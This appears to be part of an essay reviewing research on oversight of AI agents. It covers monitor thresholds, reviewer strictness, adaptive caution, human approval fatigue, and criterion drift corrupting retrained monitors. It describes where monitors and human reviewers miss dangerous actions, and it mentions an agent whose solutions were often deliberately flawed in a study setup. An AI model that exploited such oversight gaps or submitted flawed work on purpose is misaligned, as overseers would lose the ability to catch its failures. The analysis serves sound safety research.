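The rule works only if the monitor's probability and the cost refer to the same kind of failure. A monitor trained on a strict overseer's labels might give a 10% chance of failure both to a move that risks sending the hospital robot on a slow route and to one that risks a fall on the stairs. If a slow route costs 2 and a fall costs 50, the right cut-offs are 33% and 2%, so the first move should pass and the second should not. Because both moves get the same score, no single cut-off can separate them. The developers need labels that distinguish the two failures, or a severity score with an adjustable cut-off.

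### Automated reviewers at different settings

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how a reviewer's strictness affects a customer-service agent handling simulated requests to a shop and an airline. Whenever the agent tried to change something, such as an order or a booking, a stronger language model reviewed the action and passed it, sent it back for revision or aborted it. Of the three review policies tested, "Conservative" was the most lenient, despite its name. It passed 72% of the retail actions it reviewed, compared with 58% for "Balanced" and 28% for "Strict".

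| Policy | Retail: executed actions that were correct | Retail: tasks completed | Airline: executed actions that were correct | Airline: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (most lenient) | 83.4% | 50.9% | 93.3% | 42.7% |
| Balanced | 83.6% | 48.3% | 90.7% | 43.3% |
| Strict | 87.7% | 45.3% | 95.7% | 40.0% |

The strict policy gave the most reliable actions and the fewest completed tasks in both settings. The differences are small, however. The airline percentages correspond to 64, 65 and 60 successes in 150 attempts, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues write that aborts rise with strictness in both settings, but their airline figures show the most aborts under the most lenient policy. (That row of figures doesn't add up, so one may be a misprint.)

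In the airline tasks, replacing the reviewer with a weaker model lowered the share of correct actions from 90.7% to 86.0% and the share of completed tasks from 43.3% to 36.0%. A reviewer that is better at telling correct actions from incorrect ones can therefore improve both reliability and task success, whereas a stricter reviewer tends to improve one while lowering the other.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, varied the threshold of a single trained model. Their monitor reviews each action of an office agent and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. If refusing is the most probable verdict, the monitor refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two verdicts:

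q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

It executes the action if *q* is at least τ and asks otherwise, so a higher τ is stricter. The table gives two points on the trade-off between needless and missed questions. A question is needless if the action was labeled as one to execute, and missed if the action was executed but labeled as one to ask about.

| τ | Needless questions | Missed questions | Needless, new email service | Missed, new email service |
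|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4.6% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.68 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

The researchers picked a threshold of 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two error rates on the test data. In a separate run, they chose 0.65 without looking at the test data and got similar results. Before training, the same model asked needlessly 23% of the time and missed 47% of the questions it should have asked, so training improved both error rates. Error rates were higher on the email service, which the researchers had left out of training, so a threshold tuned on familiar services may not suit a new one.

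The threshold with the lowest total error also differed between services. It was 0.78 for a high-risk password manager, 0.50 for a medium-risk database and 0.38 for low-risk customer support tickets. Chen and colleagues interpret this as showing that riskier services need more caution. But total error gives the two error rates equal weight on every service, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do there. Under the cost rule, τ should be c_miss / (c_FA + c_miss) if *q* is an accurate probability that executing is right. A τ of 0.38 would then mean that a needless question about a support ticket is worse than a wrong action. With Turan's costs, τ would be 0.83 for the reversible edit and 0.98 for the deletion.

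The monitor can also account for a user's acceptance threshold. Some training examples included a short note about the user, such as a demand for confirmation before any irreversible action, and the correct verdict depended on the note. On test cases with such notes, the monitor was 87.5% accurate, compared with 74.3% at the same τ when it was trained without those examples.

### Setting strictness from results

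Developers often don't know the costs or can't trust the probabilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust strictness according to how often the agent does harm. The agent chooses from several actions, each with a usefulness score U, and one of them is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers also score every action. The penalty for action *a* in situation *s* is

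Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer *i* and a₀ is the fallback. The penalty is large when the overseers rate an action very differently from the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, so a higher λ makes it more cautious. After each action, λ changes by

η × (ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

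A more discriminating set of overseers needs a smaller λ. Overman and Bayati prove that λ is high enough to prevent all harm once it reaches B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the fallback, and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Suppose a harmful action is 0.6 more useful than the fallback and a harmless one is 0.5 more useful. If poor overseers give both a penalty of 0.2, λ must reach 3 to rule out the harmful action, and that rules out the harmless one too. If better overseers give the harmful action a penalty of 2 and the harmless one 0.2, a λ of 0.3 is enough, and the harmless action is still worth taking. (A small λ is not proof of good overseers, because doubling all their scores would halve it without changing any decision.)

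In a test on 300 programming tasks, the agent's most thorough solution was often deliberately flawed. With targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% for flawed solutions, the actual rates were 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of tasks. But the overseers' judgment contributed little. Without oversight, the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks, and 55% of its solutions were flawed. When it always used the fallback, it solved 12.0%. With the 5% target, it solved 14.3%. It would have solved about 13.5%, also with 5% flawed solutions, if it had ignored the overseers on a random one in eleven tasks and used the fallback on the rest.

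The overseers were more useful in a text adventure game in which players can act unethically. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the average reward stayed about the same (55.5 compared with 54.0). A random mixture with as many violations would have earned about 46, though the rewards varied a lot between runs.

The method needs someone to find out whether each action did harm, and it becomes stricter only after harm occurs. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The cost rule is more useful for irreversible database deletions because it can stop the first one.

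### Whether people keep to a threshold

A person's standard can move, while a program keeps applying the cut-off its developers set. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, this group was calling intermediate dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of a group that saw a constant share did not change.

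The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer. It also persisted, but was smaller, when people could win money for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer intermediate dots blue. People also widened their categories when they judged threatening faces and proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

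As an AI agent improves and serious failures become rare, its overseer may likewise start to flag actions they used to accept.

Other research found the opposite. Screeners missed more weapons in simulated airport X-rays when weapons became rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reconciled the two results in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and in one of two conditions they told people after each answer whether it was right. As blue became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others barely changed in either condition, so the shift was in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

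Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "yes" and start saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say it. The order of the conditions also mattered. In a version with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback condition first did not widen the category afterwards.

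Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites studies that found the widening in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also cites a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. An overseer who still sees an occasional grave failure may therefore drift less than one who sees only borderline cases.

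### When people stop reading the alerts

Frequent alerts can make a person more lenient in practice, even if their standards haven't changed. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure, that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%, although users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

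A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. An experiment provides better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

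The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, but the results don't include the check's false-alarm rate. They also omit the testers' false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the testers became worse at recognizing danger or just more willing to approve everything. Supervisors of robots intervene later as they come to trust the robot, which also looks like leniency in the data.

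Inattention changes the cost rule. If a reviewer catches only a share *r* of the failures they are asked about, an interruption prevents an average loss of only p × r × c_miss, and the rule becomes

p > c_FA / (c_FA + r × c_miss)

For the database deletion, the cut-off is 2% with a perfect reviewer. It rises to 11% if the reviewer catches 17% of failures, and to 29% if the reviewer catches 5%. The two higher cut-offs would let very risky deletions through without review, so a developer whose reviewer misses that many failures would do better to have a program block the deletions.

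Each interruption may also make the next one less effective. Turan modeled a reviewer who catches every danger in the first C reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a danger falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. A language model scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and the simulation varied how many of them went to the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer sees everything |
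|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises and then falls as a larger share of actions is reviewed. The agent carries out dangerous actions unchecked if there are too few reviews, while a reviewer with too many gets tired and approves them.

No human study supports this model, and its curve follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use. The percentages therefore can't be used to decide how many actions a real reviewer should see, but the model does show how more oversight could reduce safety.

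### What drift does to a retrained monitor

Developers may later retrain the monitor on the overseer's verdicts, so any drift ends up in the labels. If they used approval logs from people like Anthropic's testers, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would be labelled "acceptable". A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would give a dangerous command a 14% chance of rejection, so it would never flag one at a 50% cut-off. It might still rank dangerous commands above ordinary ones, since users reject only about 3% of all requests. But late in a session, when people reject only 5% of dangerous commands, the labels would hardly distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

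The monitor's decisions can make this worse. Suppose it interrupts the overseer when it estimates that an action has more than a 2% chance of failure, and the overseer catches half of the failures among the actions it reviews. After retraining on the overseer's labels, the monitor's estimates are half what they should be, so an action with a 3% chance of failure scores 1.5% and passes without review. If the developers count every unreviewed action as acceptable, the next version will learn that such actions are perfectly safe.

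A widening standard has the opposite effect. A moderate overseer flagged 150 of the hospital robot's 1,000 weekly actions, 120 with medium value gaps and 30 with large ones. Suppose the robot improves until only 30 actions have medium gaps and 5 have large ones, while the usual 250 have small ones. The overseer would flag 35 actions by its original standard. If it has also begun to flag 40% of the small gaps, it would flag 135, and the robot would seem to have hardly improved. A monitor retrained on these flags would learn to interrupt for trivial errors, which would use up more of the overseer's attention.

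Even with correct labels, a retrained model can start to miss failures as they become rare. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of examples in which one category became rare halfway through, while the labeling rule stayed the same. When tested on data where that category was rare, the network found only 61% of the rare cases. People without feedback do the reverse and widen the category, so the network's tendency might partly offset an overseer's widening standard. If the overseer is tired, its fatigue and the network's tendency would both lead to more misses. The network still separated the two categories well, so a lower cut-off should recover many of the missed cases.

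Developers can check for drift by testing overseers during normal work. They can plant dangerous actions, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, to measure how many an overseer catches, and harmless ones to measure false alarms. Showing an overseer old cases again would reveal whether their standard has changed. If the log also records how many requests the overseer had already answered, developers can leave out approvals from the stretches in which overseers missed the planted dangers.
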